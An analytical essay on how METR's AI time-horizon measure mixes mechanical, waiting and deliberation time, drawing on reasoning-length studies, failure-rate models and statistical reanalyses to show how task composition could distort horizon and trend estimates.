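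The six weeks implied by Greenblatt's 20-fold estimate fall within the range for gotree, but this supports the estimate only weakly. The human time for gotree is an expert guess whose upper end is more than eight times its lower end, and the 56% covers programs of very different lengths. Rein's and Greenblatt's evidence also overlaps, since Greenblatt mentions METR and Epoch AI's then-unpublished results among his reasons.

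Epoch AI can't rule out that memory also helped the agents, since the original programs are public and models have probably seen their code in training. But memory probably doesn't explain most of the results, because agents rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised in Epoch AI's check, and failed on some that they apparently had memorised.

MirrorCode gives every agent the same tests and tools, so it can't show how much easily obtained feedback helps them. Researchers could find out by having agents rebuild the same programs from a written description, without the scoring tool or the original program to compare against. They would also have to measure the human time again, because people would lose the feedback too.

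### Dividing a long project into short shifts

In the comments on Greenblatt's essay, a reader argued that a project like gotree may not be a long task in the sense that matters. The reader proposed asking how few hours, T, each person could work on the project if an unlimited supply of people were available to finish it. For rebuilding a program, T could be a few days even if one person would need a year. Each newcomer can pick a failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, write the missing part, and use the other tests to check that nothing else broke.

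METR already treats a thousand independent mathematics problems as one short task repeated. The reader's proposal applies similar reasoning to work in which each person builds on what the last one left. How short the shifts can be depends on how long a newcomer needs to catch up. If catching up takes s hours and the rest of the shift is productive, the relay needs more labour than one person working alone by a factor of

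$$\frac{\text{relay labour}}{\text{normal labour}} = \frac{T}{T - s}$$

Suppose a newcomer needs ten hours to read the code and notes. Working in 40-hour shifts then raises the total labour by a third, and working in 12-hour shifts multiplies it by six. Greenblatt accepted the general idea but suggested capping the total at about 100 times normal, because otherwise absurdly short shifts could count if someone paid for enough of them. Here, the cap rules out shifts shorter than about ten hours and six minutes.

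The formula assumes that notes preserve everything a newcomer needs and that the work can stop anywhere. A design decision that takes three days of continuous thought would require shifts of more than three days, however good the notes were. Redwood Research published a comment from another reader who guessed that most tasks could be divided into eight-hour pieces. If so, an agent that could divide up a project and reliably handle eight hours of work could complete projects of almost any length.

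In Greenblatt's version, an AI system has a relay horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members are each replaced after a week, within the cap on labour. He agreed that on this measure the systems of early 2026 probably had a horizon of a few days, rather than months, on easily checked software tasks. He also pointed out that agents are very good at catching up on a complicated project if someone has written down its state reasonably clearly. Catching up is largely reading, so a shift barely long enough for a person could leave an agent plenty of time to work.

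Greenblatt objected that a relay horizon is harder to translate into practical effects. A relay horizon of one week could cover a year-long project that divides well but exclude a month-long project that doesn't. He thought a system with a one-week relay horizon might speed up AI research a lot, while an ordinary one-week horizon would be much less significant. He suggested keeping the ordinary definition and estimating horizons separately for different groups of tasks.

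If easy checking is the main reason for the long horizons, agents should do well on tasks that are easy to check but hard to divide, whereas they should do noticeably worse if the main reason is easy division. Greenblatt's project of improving already optimised research code is one possible example of such a task, and progress there was slow. But the project also needed new ideas, which he had excluded from his 20-fold estimate, so it doesn't show which reason matters more.

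The reader also expected a relay of people to make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover, and to leave code that is hard to maintain. Greenblatt's agents similarly wrote buggy, low-quality code, though their programs did much of what he wanted.

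## Thinking time and AI failure

Deliberation time may be the part of human time that best shows how hard a task is for AI. AI systems do most mechanical work quickly, and waiting adds little difficulty. If so, the technician's forty minutes of thinking would predict AI failure far better than the clerk's fifty minutes of reading and typing. The best-known evidence comes from experiments with short puzzles, and most of it concerns how much reasoning AI systems write rather than how often they fail.

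### Puzzles that take both people and AI longer

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) compared people's response times with the length of an AI model's written reasoning. The preprint covered four kinds of problem, and the published version covered seven: sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, checking whether statements are consistent, working out relations between things, intuitive judgments about causes, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

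DeepSeek-R1 is a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports correlations between the length of that reasoning and the time humans took on seven kinds of problem. Within a single kind of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57. Across the seven kinds, the correlation between average human time and average reasoning length was 0.97.

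The 0.97 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven points. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that arithmetic took both people and models the least effort and ARC puzzles the most, but almost any measure of effort would rank a sum below a grid puzzle. The 0.57 correlation is more useful for ranking tasks of the same kind. It means that human time and reasoning length share about 32% of their variation.

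Some of that overlap may come from reading, since a longer problem takes people longer to read and may also lead a model to write more. Arthur (2026) removed this effect in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. He gave 120 people 40 questions each from a set of 160. For each question, people read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The two choices are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance.

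People took less than 14 seconds per question on average, but the length of the question still accounted for 45% of the variation in their times. Removing the effect of length leaves a measure closer to deliberation time. Across seven reasoning models, the correlation between this measure and reasoning length ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, so reasoning length accounted for 5% to 30% of the remaining variation. The correlations are weak partly because the models' output is noisy. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B at a more random setting, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

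Newer commercial models' reasoning length was a weaker predictor of human response time on a different task. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people and eight models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5, how likely one event was to follow from another, such as crops dying after a drought. No model's reasoning length had a correlation above 0.25 with human response time. Reasoning length correlated more strongly with how much people disagreed with each other, at 0.50 for Gemini 3.

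The relationship was also weak for ARC puzzles, the most demanding of the seven kinds. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data and found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 across puzzles for five reasoning models. (These are rank correlations, so they aren't exactly comparable with the 0.57.)

Mechanical work may be part of the explanation, because human task times include it and a model's reasoning tokens do not. People solve ARC puzzles by editing a grid on the screen. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. At 1.3 seconds per click, the standard time from the keystroke-level model, the clicking would take about 21 seconds for the fastest quarter and 103 seconds for the slowest.

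### Why AI reasoning is an imperfect counterpart to human thinking

De Varda counted tokens because a model's response time in seconds depends more on the hardware than on the problem. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, add that providers process requests in batches and that networks cause delays. They propose an AI version of van der Linden's response-time model:

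$$\log T_{ij} = \tau_i + \phi_i\,\zeta_j + \beta^{\top} Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

T is the number of seconds, tokens or computing operations model j uses on question i. τ is the question's own contribution. ζ is the model's general tendency to use a lot of time or computation, and φ is how strongly that tendency affects this question. Z contains outside influences such as server load and settings, β gives the size of their effects, and ε is random variation. If a busy server doubles every response time, T measured in seconds also doubles, although τ and the reasoning stay the same. An analyst who doesn't know Z can't tell whether a long response time comes from a slow server or a hard question.

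Server load doesn't affect token counts, but the model's settings do. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning made up 76.7% of GPT-5.5's cost on graduate-level science questions at the "high" effort setting and 85.5% at the next setting up. If the other costs stayed the same, the model wrote about 80% more reasoning for the same questions at the higher setting. Higher settings often improved accuracy only slightly.

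This matters less if the aim is only to rank problems. Hu and Wang ran two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings on six of the seven kinds of problem. The six kinds ranked the same by reasoning length at every setting, and the correlation with human time stayed at about 0.89. But the setting changed length only modestly in these models, so the experiment doesn't show what a large change would do.

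Training seems to matter more. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which developers trained small models to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones. The small models still wrote long arguments, but the average correlation with human time fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

A model can also do work it doesn't write down. Arthur cites experiments in which models did as well on some tasks with meaningless filler tokens as with a written argument, and others in which models reasoned without producing any words. When Kamath and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.6, it returned no reasoning. A token count would put its thinking time at zero, which can't be a good measure of how hard the questions were for it. Most studies of this kind use open models because their reasoning is visible, which leaves out many of the most capable systems.

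### Long reasoning and wrong answers

Longer attempts can be a sign of failure for AI but of success for people. On the ARC puzzles, the models' failed attempts were typically 2.2 times as long as their successful ones, whereas people's failed attempts were 8% shorter. Harder puzzles take longer and produce more failures, so Wang also compared attempts at the same puzzle. In that comparison, people's successful attempts were about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were still longer than their successful ones.

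Wang's explanation is that people sometimes give up early when they see little chance of progress, while models carry on. The models used phrases like "wait" and "actually" more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, even when the attempts were the same length. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, OpenAI's o3 fit this pattern on an oral surgery exam, taking a median of 2.5 seconds for wrong answers and 2.0 for right ones, but GPT-4o showed no difference.

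These results give METR some reason to leave out failed human attempts. If people abandon the hardest problems early, including those attempts would make hard problems look quick to solve.

Reasoning length measures only AI effort, which can rise without any failures. In Hu and Wang's data, people took longer on sums with three numbers than on sums with two, and the models wrote more reasoning for them. But the reasoning models made almost no mistakes in arithmetic, so Wang had to leave it out of his comparison of right and wrong answers. For these sums, human thinking time predicted how much the models wrote but was almost no use for predicting whether they would fail.

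Arthur did compare human and AI failures. People's answers were right 82.5% of the time on questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, and 47.8% of the time on questions it got wrong. Across all the models, the correlation between human and AI accuracy was 0.67 after adjusting for length. People and AI therefore tend to fail on the same questions, at least in this set.

This evidence is about human errors, though, rather than human time. It also rests on few failures, since the percentages imply that R1 got only about 17 of the 160 questions wrong. With two options, an accuracy of 48% means people were split almost evenly. Some of the official answers may be debatable, in which case people and models could both "fail" a question that doesn't require much thought.

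### Deliberation as a search

There is also a theoretical argument for deliberation time. Someone solving a hard problem thinks of possible steps, works out where each would lead, tries the promising ones and learns from the results. With b plausible options at each stage and a solution d stages away, there are b^d sequences to consider.

Suppose the technician has three options at each stage and needs ten seconds to think through a sequence. Thinking through all 243 sequences of a five-stage problem would take about 41 minutes, and all 59,049 sequences of a ten-stage problem would take about 164 hours. Nobody does this, so a skilled technician has to rule out most sequences early. If AI systems have to search in the same way, the time a skilled person spends thinking should indicate how much searching a problem requires.

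The argument also offers a reason for the shape of METR's curve. Let thinking time be t = c·b^d, where c is the time per sequence, and suppose each extra stage lowers the logarithm of an AI system's odds of success by k. Then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - kd = a' - \frac{k}{\ln b}\,\ln t$$

where a and a′ are constants. This is METR's formula with a slope β of k/ln b. For o3, whose slope was about 0.86, three options per stage would mean that each extra stage multiplies the odds of success by 0.39. Other explanations could produce the same curve, so the match isn't strong evidence that tasks really work like this.

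People seem to spend more time thinking when it helps more. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, measured how long players thought before each move in over 12 million games. Players thought longer in positions where more calculation was more useful, and the effect was larger for stronger players. But chess programs beat the best human players, so a program is not necessarily likely to go wrong in a position that takes a grandmaster twenty minutes.

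The search argument assumes that mechanical work takes up little of the task time and that the AI faces roughly the same search as the person. If the AI's first guesses are better or worse than the person's, the difference grows with every stage, as the table shows.

| Plausible options per stage | Sequences in five stages | Sequences in ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| Two (AI with better guesses) | 32 | 1,024 |
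| Three (person) | 243 | 59,049 |
| Four (AI with worse guesses) | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

The person has about 8 times as many sequences to consider as the AI with better guesses on the shorter problem, and 58 times as many on the longer one. The AI with worse guesses has 4 times as many as the person on the shorter problem and 18 times as many on the longer one. Multiplying a person's thinking time by a fixed number therefore doesn't give the size of an AI's search. An agent can also fail because it loses track of its plan, however small the search is.

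### Why people may think for a long time about something easy for AI

In *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, Scholl (2025) doubts that time can measure different kinds of difficulty on one scale. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage. Scholl asks whether it makes sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard as Shannon's.

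Separating the components answers part of this objection. Amundsen's ship spent most of the three years in winter quarters, so a lot of his total was waiting. Shannon's five years are a bigger problem for the assumption, because much of that time presumably went into thinking. Even an exact count of the hours wouldn't show whether an AI system would need a similar effort, find the idea at once, or never find it.

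One reader replied that METR's scale doesn't need a theory of difficulty, because it describes a regular trend, much as scaling laws describe how language models improve with size. This is a reasonable defence of using total time, for which METR has measured a trend, but it doesn't apply to deliberation time, which METR hasn't separated from the rest of the task.

People may think for a long time because they lack relevant knowledge. Another reader pointed out that many math competition problems become easy with the right tool. A student might spend two hours on a geometry problem that takes five minutes with a theorem the student has never seen. A model that has read the theorem may not need to search for a solution. Timing only people with relevant training, as METR does, reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

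Limited memory can have a similar effect. Suppose a lawyer has to check whether any two of 40 clauses contradict each other. Checking all 780 pairs at five seconds each takes 65 minutes, partly because the lawyer can't remember all the clauses and has to reread them. A language model has the whole contract in its input. It may still miss a contradiction, but for reasons other than forgetting an earlier clause.

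A long thinking time can also be bad luck, because some problems depend on one idea that may come early or late. If equally able people working on such a problem have the same chance of finding the idea in every hour and need 20 hours on average, one in ten will find it within about two hours and one in ten will need more than 46. With four successful attempts, about as many as METR typically collects in total, the geometric mean would still typically be off by a factor of nearly two.

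Even in people, time is only a rough measure of mental effort. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 836 people did short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article, either alone or with an AI assistant. The correlation between task time and reported effort was only 0.26. Overall, the assistant made the tasks feel easier without making them significantly faster. The effort score includes feeling stressed or rushed, so it isn't a pure measure of thinking.

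### Quick judgments that are hard for AI

A short deliberation time can also make a task look easier than it is. An experienced researcher may glance at a graph and see that a result is too good to be true, probably because the test data got into the training data. That takes ten seconds, but it draws on years of experience that the measured time doesn't include. In the diffusion model, too, a short decision time doesn't always mean an easy problem.

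Suppose a 40-hour research project includes ten such decisions, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. Together they take a person 100 seconds, or 0.07% of the project's time. An AI system that gets each decision right 80% of the time, independently of the others, has an 11% chance of getting all ten right. Almost all of the risk could then come from decisions that account for very little of the deliberation time.

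Greenblatt's experience suggests that real projects can be somewhat like this. In his essay for Redwood Research, he writes that AI systems in many domains have quite bad "taste" and "judgment", his terms for making good decisions when the answer isn't obvious. This was his biggest obstacle when he tried to automate small AI safety projects in early 2026. The agents made poor choices or judged something to be good when it wasn't.

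Many of the agents' mistakes were obvious to a person who knew little about the project. Greenblatt expected large benefits from having someone give the agents tips for 15 minutes a day, about 3% of an eight-hour working day. He also found that agents weren't very good at using the advice they got.

He thinks judgment is improving much more slowly than the ability to do long tasks. He tentatively suggests that judgment comes mainly from pretraining, in which models learn to predict text, or from practice in the specific field, and that it doesn't transfer well between fields. This would fit his 20-fold estimate for easily checked software, where test results can make up for poor decisions. He could also partly compensate for bad judgment by having the agents do a project much more thoroughly, though they would do a lot of low-value work.

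These are one researcher's impressions, and Greenblatt suspects that some of what looked like stupidity came from badly designed training rewards. Newer models have also improved, as METR's verdict on the tests Opus 5.5 designed shows.

Kamath and colleagues provide a more controlled example of a quick judgment, though an everyday one. When a new group of people rated 30 of the study's inferences, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the first group's. The models mostly agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely, but they rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale, even where people did. These questions have no right answers, so the difference isn't strictly a failure. More deliberation didn't remove it, since raising the models' reasoning effort on the same 30 inferences never changed their median rating by a statistically significant amount.

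## How a mixture of components distorts the time scale

If an AI system is more likely to fail on work that takes a human a minute of thinking than on work that takes a minute of typing, tasks that take humans the same time may not be equally hard for it. Its time horizon then depends partly on how much typing the test tasks contain. A simple model can show how large this effect might be and which conclusions about AI progress it would change.

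### The same failure rate for every minute

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a very simple explanation of METR's results. He supposed that an AI agent has a constant failure rate per minute of human time. In every minute that a task would take a person, the agent has the same small chance of failing, however much of the task it has already done. If that rate is λ, the chance S of completing a task of T minutes is

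$$S = e^{-\lambda T}$$

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls the 50% horizon the agent's half-life. This half-life equals ln 2 divided by λ. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

As with amalgamation, failing any part of a long task means failing the whole task. An hour-long task is exactly as hard as six ten-minute tasks in a row, so it doesn't matter how finely we divide it.

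The model also predicts the ratios between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system in METR's first paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considers within the margin of error. He found that his curve fit the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, though it uses one number per AI system instead of two.

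Ord didn't expect this to hold for every kind of task. He mentions rote mathematics, which can take people an extremely long time and computers almost none, and simple spatial puzzles, which people solve quickly but AI systems often fail.

### A separate failure rate for each component

In Ord's model, a minute of copying is as risky as a minute of diagnosis. To drop that assumption, we can divide human time T into mechanical time M, waiting time W and deliberation time C:

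$$T = M + W + C$$

(If a person reads and thinks in the same minute, that minute has to go into just one of the three.) Each component then gets its own failure rate, a for mechanical time, w for waiting and c for deliberation:

$$\ln S = -(aM + wW + cC)$$

If the three rates are equal, this is Ord's model, but if they differ, the chance of success depends on how the task's time is divided among the components as well as on its total length.

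Nobody has measured these rates, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Let a be 0.001 per minute, w zero and c 0.02, which makes a minute of deliberation 20 times as risky as a minute of mechanical work. For an hour with 50 minutes of mechanical work and 10 of deliberation, the chance of success is

$$S = e^{-(0.001 \times 50 \,+\, 0.02 \times 10)} = e^{-0.25} \approx 78\%$$

For an hour with 10 minutes of mechanical work and 50 of deliberation, the exponent is −1.01, so the AI system has a 36% chance of completing the work. The same calculation gives an 86% chance for the clerk's hour and a 44% chance for the technician's.

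The table shows the horizons that the same AI system would have if every task in a suite had the same composition.

| Composition of each hour | Chance of completing one hour | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes mechanical, 10 deliberation | 78% | 166 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 30 minutes mechanical, 30 deliberation | 53% | 66 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 10 minutes mechanical, 50 deliberation | 36% | 41 minutes | 13 minutes |

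For the same AI system, the 50% horizon is four times as long on the most mechanical suite as on the least mechanical one. Waiting can lengthen the horizon further. If every hour in the top row came with an hour of waiting, the system would still have a 78% chance of completing the work, but the human time would be two hours and the 50% horizon would double to 333 minutes.

A suite's composition also affects how much an improvement in the AI system raises its horizon. If the system stopped making mechanical errors, its horizon would rise from 166 to 208 minutes on the most mechanical suite, but only from 41 to 42 on the least mechanical. If it instead halved its failure rate in deliberation, the horizons would rise to 277 and 82 minutes.

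The model is too simple to predict real results. It omits error correction and the effect of slow results, and it makes risk proportional to time, which would be badly wrong for a project that depends on a few ten-second judgments. It is still useful for working out the direction of each distortion and roughly what would produce a large one.

### The calculator as a limiting case

A pocket calculator is an extreme example of an AI system with a mechanical failure rate of zero. Someone who multiplies two six-digit numbers on paper has to do 36 single-digit multiplications and add up the results. A calculator with room for 12 digits always gets the answer right, because the product never has more than 12 digits. A thousand such problems would take the person days, but the calculator would still make no mistakes, so its 50% horizon on these problems is infinite.

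The same calculator can fail on a problem that takes a person much less time. Multiplying a 12-digit number by a one-digit number requires only 12 single-digit multiplications, but the product can have 13 digits, too many for the calculator. The calculator is limited by the number of digits in the result, which human time predicts poorly.

*METR Time Horizon 2.0*, a parody posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies METR's method to Microsoft Excel. Excel completed 19 of 23 tasks, including a simulation that would take a person eleven months by hand and took Excel 51 seconds. Excel's 50% horizon on the fitted curve was 54 working weeks.

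A METR researcher replied in the comments that nobody would pay a person to invert a 200-by-200 matrix by hand, and that a fairer comparison would be a programmer with a reasonably fast computer, who would need perhaps an hour or two. This answers the parody well, but it also shows that mechanical time depends on the person's tools. The people METR times have modern computers, so their times include very little arithmetic, but they do include typing and reading, which a language model does about as easily as Excel multiplies.

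### Why a mixture flattens the success curve

Tasks in a real suite combine mechanical work and deliberation in many different proportions. As an extreme case, suppose that half of the tasks at every length are purely mechanical and half are purely deliberation, with the same illustrative failure rates as before. The last column of the table shows what Ord's model would predict for an AI system with the same 50% horizon, about 112 minutes.

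| Task length | Mechanical tasks | Deliberation tasks | Average of both | One constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 74% | 86% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 30% | 62% | 69% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 1% | 40% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 62% | Under 0.1% | 31% | 5% |

The average success rate is lower than Ord's model predicts on short tasks and higher on long ones, so the curve is flatter. The 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, or 21% of the 50% horizon, compared with 32% for a single constant rate. The average success rate on eight-hour tasks is three in ten, but the AI system would complete most of the mechanical ones and practically none of the others.

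On METR's logistic curve, the slope β determines how far apart the two horizons are. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = 4^{-1/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1, and a sixteenth when the slope is 0.5. Zhao (2026) fitted such curves to METR's public data in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The horizons in the table come from those fits to the enlarged suite, so they differ from the ones METR published. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

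| AI system | 50% horizon (minutes) | Slope β | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon | 80% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 188 | 0.90 | 22% | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 241 | 0.79 | 17% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 | 0.80 | 18% | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 | 0.61 | 10% | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,029 | 0.67 | 13% | 129 |

All of these ratios are below the 32% that Ord's model predicts, and the curves are flattest for the two systems with the longest horizons. A wide mixture of compositions could cause this, but there are at least two other explanations.

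AI systems sometimes fail very easy tasks. Alexander Barry, in METR's March 2026 note on its statistical assumptions, points out that the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. When he changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

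The other explanation is error in the human times. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates METR uses when it has no timing are within a factor of four. Such errors flatten the curve just as a mixture does, because they put tasks of different lengths at the same point on the scale. When he tried to correct for them, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 36% to 7 hours 38 minutes, and its 80% horizon rose by 9% to 1 hour 16 minutes. He considers the correction very uncertain.

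A flat curve can also be mistaken for evidence that an AI system becomes more reliable as it works. In the half-and-half suite, the average curve implies a failure rate of 1.05% per minute for the shortest tasks and 0.12% per minute for four-hour tasks. The rate for each kind of task is constant, but almost all of the successes at four hours are on mechanical tasks.

Ord described this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper but nevertheless gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites newer fits that use a Weibull curve, which has an extra number k that determines how the failure rate changes. The rate falls during a task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fits gave a k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and Ord concluded that failure rates decline as a task goes on.

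Zhao shows that this conclusion doesn't follow, because when tasks can differ in difficulty, a logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 can come from tasks whose failure rate falls, stays constant or rises. Zhao also simulated tasks of unequal difficulty that each had a constant failure rate. A Weibull curve fitted to all of them together had a k of 0.53, close to the value Ord found persuasive.

The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. According to Ord, the 99% horizon on the Weibull curve is a twentieth of that on METR's logistic curve, and the data don't show which is right. If the flattening occurs because tasks contain different mixes of components, neither number would be much use to an employer, because an agent might be over 99% reliable on ten minutes of data entry but much less reliable on ten minutes of diagnosis.

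### Whether composition varies with total time or with deliberation

A mixture can also stretch the time scale, depending on how each task's mix of components is determined. Suppose AI failure depends only on deliberation time, and consider two ways of building a test suite.

In one case, the designers first decide how long the tasks should be, then vary the mix of mechanical work and deliberation in the same way at every length, so the mix is independent of total time. A typical two-hour task then contains twice as much deliberation as a typical one-hour task. Variation in the mix makes human time a noisy measure of difficulty, but it doesn't stretch the time scale.

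In the other, the designers choose problems by how much thought they need, and each problem brings an unrelated amount of typing and waiting. Composition is now independent of deliberation time. The longest tasks tend to be long partly because they contain an unusual amount of typing or waiting, so doubling the total time less than doubles the typical deliberation time. If the logarithms of both quantities follow a bell curve, typical deliberation time grows in proportion to T^b, where

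$$b = \frac{\mathrm{var}(\ln C)}{\mathrm{var}(\ln C) + \mathrm{var}(\ln s)}$$

and s is deliberation's share of the total time. If deliberation time and its share vary equally, b is 0.5, and a task ten times as long typically contains only 3.2 times as much deliberation. If the standard deviation of ln C is three times that of ln s, b is 0.9 and the factor is 7.9. METR's tasks range from seconds to more than a day, so b could be close to 1 for the suite as a whole. It would be lower for a suite that covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

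Statisticians make the same distinction for measurement errors, which they call Berkson if they are independent of the recorded value and classical if they are independent of the true value. Zhao points out that the method Barry used to correct for errors in human times treats both types the same way. Barry added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This can work well for classical error, but it overcorrects for Berkson error.

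METR's tasks were probably chosen partly by length and partly by AI difficulty. The suite's designers wanted a wide range of lengths, but METR also says that it mostly makes tasks that current models can't do but that models might manage in one or two years. If difficulty comes mainly from deliberation, the longest tasks may therefore contain more typing and waiting, relative to thought, than shorter ones.

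### What composition does to the trend

The most important objection is that a stable mixture doesn't change the trend. If deliberation always takes up a quarter of human time, an AI system that can handle one hour of deliberation has a horizon of four hours in total time. When its deliberation horizon doubles to two hours, its total horizon doubles to eight. The total horizon is always four times the deliberation horizon, so both have the same doubling time.

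The doubling time changes only if the composition changes with task length. Suppose that failure depends only on deliberation time and that deliberation time grows in proportion to T^γ. If the deliberation horizon doubles every d months, then after t months

$$C_{50} \propto 2^{t/d} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T_{50} \propto C_{50}^{1/\gamma} \propto 2^{t/(\gamma d)}$$

so the horizon in total time doubles every γd months. With γ at 0.8, a doubling time of 7 months in deliberation hours becomes 5.6 months in total hours. Progress looks faster because longer tasks contain proportionally less of what makes tasks hard. With γ at 1.2, the doubling time becomes 8.4 months and progress looks slower.

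If γ is 0.8, deliberation's share of task time falls as tasks get longer. If it takes up half of a one-hour task, it would take up only 20% of a 100-hour task. With the same starting point and a γ of 1.2, deliberation would take up all of a 32-hour task, so γ couldn't stay at 1.2 for longer tasks.

The mixture changes the long-run trend fairly little because task lengths span such a wide range, a factor of roughly 10,000 according to METR. If deliberation's share of task time halved between the shortest and the longest tasks, γ would be about 0.92, and a doubling time of 7 months would become 6.5 months. For it to fall to 5.6 months, the share would have to shrink more than sixfold.

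Claims about recent acceleration are more vulnerable to this distortion because they depend on a narrower range of task lengths. If the share halved between two-hour and 16-hour tasks, γ would be 0.67 over that range, and the doubling time would appear to drop from 7 months to 4.7 while AI systems progressed through it. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a similar concern about long tasks that nobody has timed. If METR's estimates for these tasks are consistently too high or too low, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

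It is still hard to explain all of the recent acceleration this way. For a doubling time of 7 months to look like the 3.6 months reported for the newest systems, γ would have to be 0.51. Deliberation's share would then have to fall almost fourfold as tasks lengthen from two and a half hours to 40 hours. That would be a very large drop, though nobody has measured whether it happens.

Results at different success rates provide a weak check on whether γ changes with task length. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons doubled every 207 days and 80% horizons every 204. The 80% horizon falls on tasks about a fifth as long, so the two doubling times should differ if γ changes much with length. Their similarity suggests that γ was fairly steady over the task lengths that 2025 systems could handle. It doesn't suggest that γ was 1, since a steady γ of 0.8 would shorten both doubling times equally.

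ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, in which the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, also left out one error that grows with task difficulty. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish faster. Their times would then understate how long the hardest tasks take and make progress look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

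### Total time as a measure of labour replaced

Total time may also be the right measure even if it mixes easy and hard minutes. In his METR post, Thomas Kwa describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace with 50% success. An employer who pays the clerk and the technician the same wage saves an hour's pay when an AI system does either job, even though one of the jobs is an hour of typing.

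This defence supports active time better than total time, because people can often do other work while they wait. The reply to the Excel parody adds the condition that someone would otherwise have paid a person to do the work that way.

An employer also needs to know which tasks the AI system will complete. With the illustrative failure rates, ten jobs like the clerk's would save 8.6 hours of labour on average and ten like the technician's would save 4.4, before subtracting the time spent checking the work. Total task time determines how much labour each success saves, but the difference between 8.6 and 4.4 hours comes from the mix of mechanical and cognitive work.

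METR warns against assuming that every task within an AI system's time horizon should be handed over to it. Some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon may halve how often a person has to step in, but each remaining failure will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

### What METR's data show

Statisticians have found several patterns in METR's data that a mixture of components would produce. None of their analyses breaks human time into components, so they can't show that a mixture is the cause.

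Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's AI difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and fitted a flexible curve to find how it depends on human time. For AI system j and task i, their model is roughly

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log T_i) + \text{deviation}$$

Here α is the system's ability, θ is the task's AI difficulty, and f converts human time to difficulty. METR's method in effect assumes that f is a straight line. The fitted f is close to straight except for a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The curved version also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight version did, on all 12 measures used.

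In the component model, difficulty stays flat if longer tasks contain more mechanical work but no more deliberation. Suppose a two-minute task and a 30-minute task each contain 90 seconds of deliberation. With the illustrative rates, the chances of success are 97% and 94%. But the mechanical share of the time would have to rise from 25% to 95%, which seems extreme for tasks that software engineers do.

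A change in the type of task is at least as plausible. METR assembled its suite from three collections, with 66 very short tasks, 157 mostly longer ones and five large research-engineering tasks. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, because the types that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the result there.

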